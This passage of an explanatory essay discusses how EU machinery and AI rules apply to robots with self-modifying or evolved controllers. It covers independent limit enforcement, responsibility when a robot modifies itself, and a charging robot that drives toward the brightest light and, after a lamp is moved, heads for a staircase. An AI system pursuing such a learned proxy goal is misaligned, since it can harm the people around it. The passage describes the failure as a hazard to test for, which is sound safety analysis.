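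The AI Act's rule suggests a sensible compromise, although it no longer applies directly to most machinery. The manufacturer could set limits in advance, such as a maximum speed and a minimum margin of stability, and test the robot at those limits. Only a gait within them would then count as a planned change. The robot would need an independent system to enforce the limits, since its evolving controller might break them.

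Under the Machinery Regulation, a person who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A robot that modifies itself isn't a person, so self-modification could reopen the responsibility gap. The owner could blame the manufacturer for supplying the search algorithm, and the manufacturer could blame the owner for letting the robot run with a broken leg.

Whether a system needs third-party assessment at all is a separate question. A learning system that only controls walking probably doesn't perform a safety function, so its ability to evolve wouldn't place it in the self-evolving categories. It would belong in them if it also stopped the robot from hitting people.

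### Rules about behaviour and not goals

These provisions regulate risks, intended uses and changes to the machine, and none of them requires anyone to establish what the machine's goals are. This is practical because an inspector can measure a robot's speed or check that it stays in its area, while researchers still disagree about the battery-charging robot's goals.

But a machine can become dangerous without changing. Suppose someone sells a full-sized version of the charging robot to a warehouse where the brightest light is above the charger, as it was during the robot's evolution. A year later, the owner installs a brighter lamp at the top of a staircase. When the battery runs low, the robot drives to the stairs. Nobody has modified the robot, and it still drives toward the brightest light when it needs charging, so the rules on substantial modification don't apply.

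Manufacturers should catch this fault in their original risk assessment, where they have to consider how people will use a machine and how they might foreseeably misuse it. Moving a lamp is an easy change to foresee. The robot would still pass a test in any warehouse where the light and the charger were together, so the tester would have to separate them, as Floreano did, to find the fault. Regulators could require that kind of test for evolved controllers. Manufacturers would list what always occurred together during evolution, then test the machine with those things apart.
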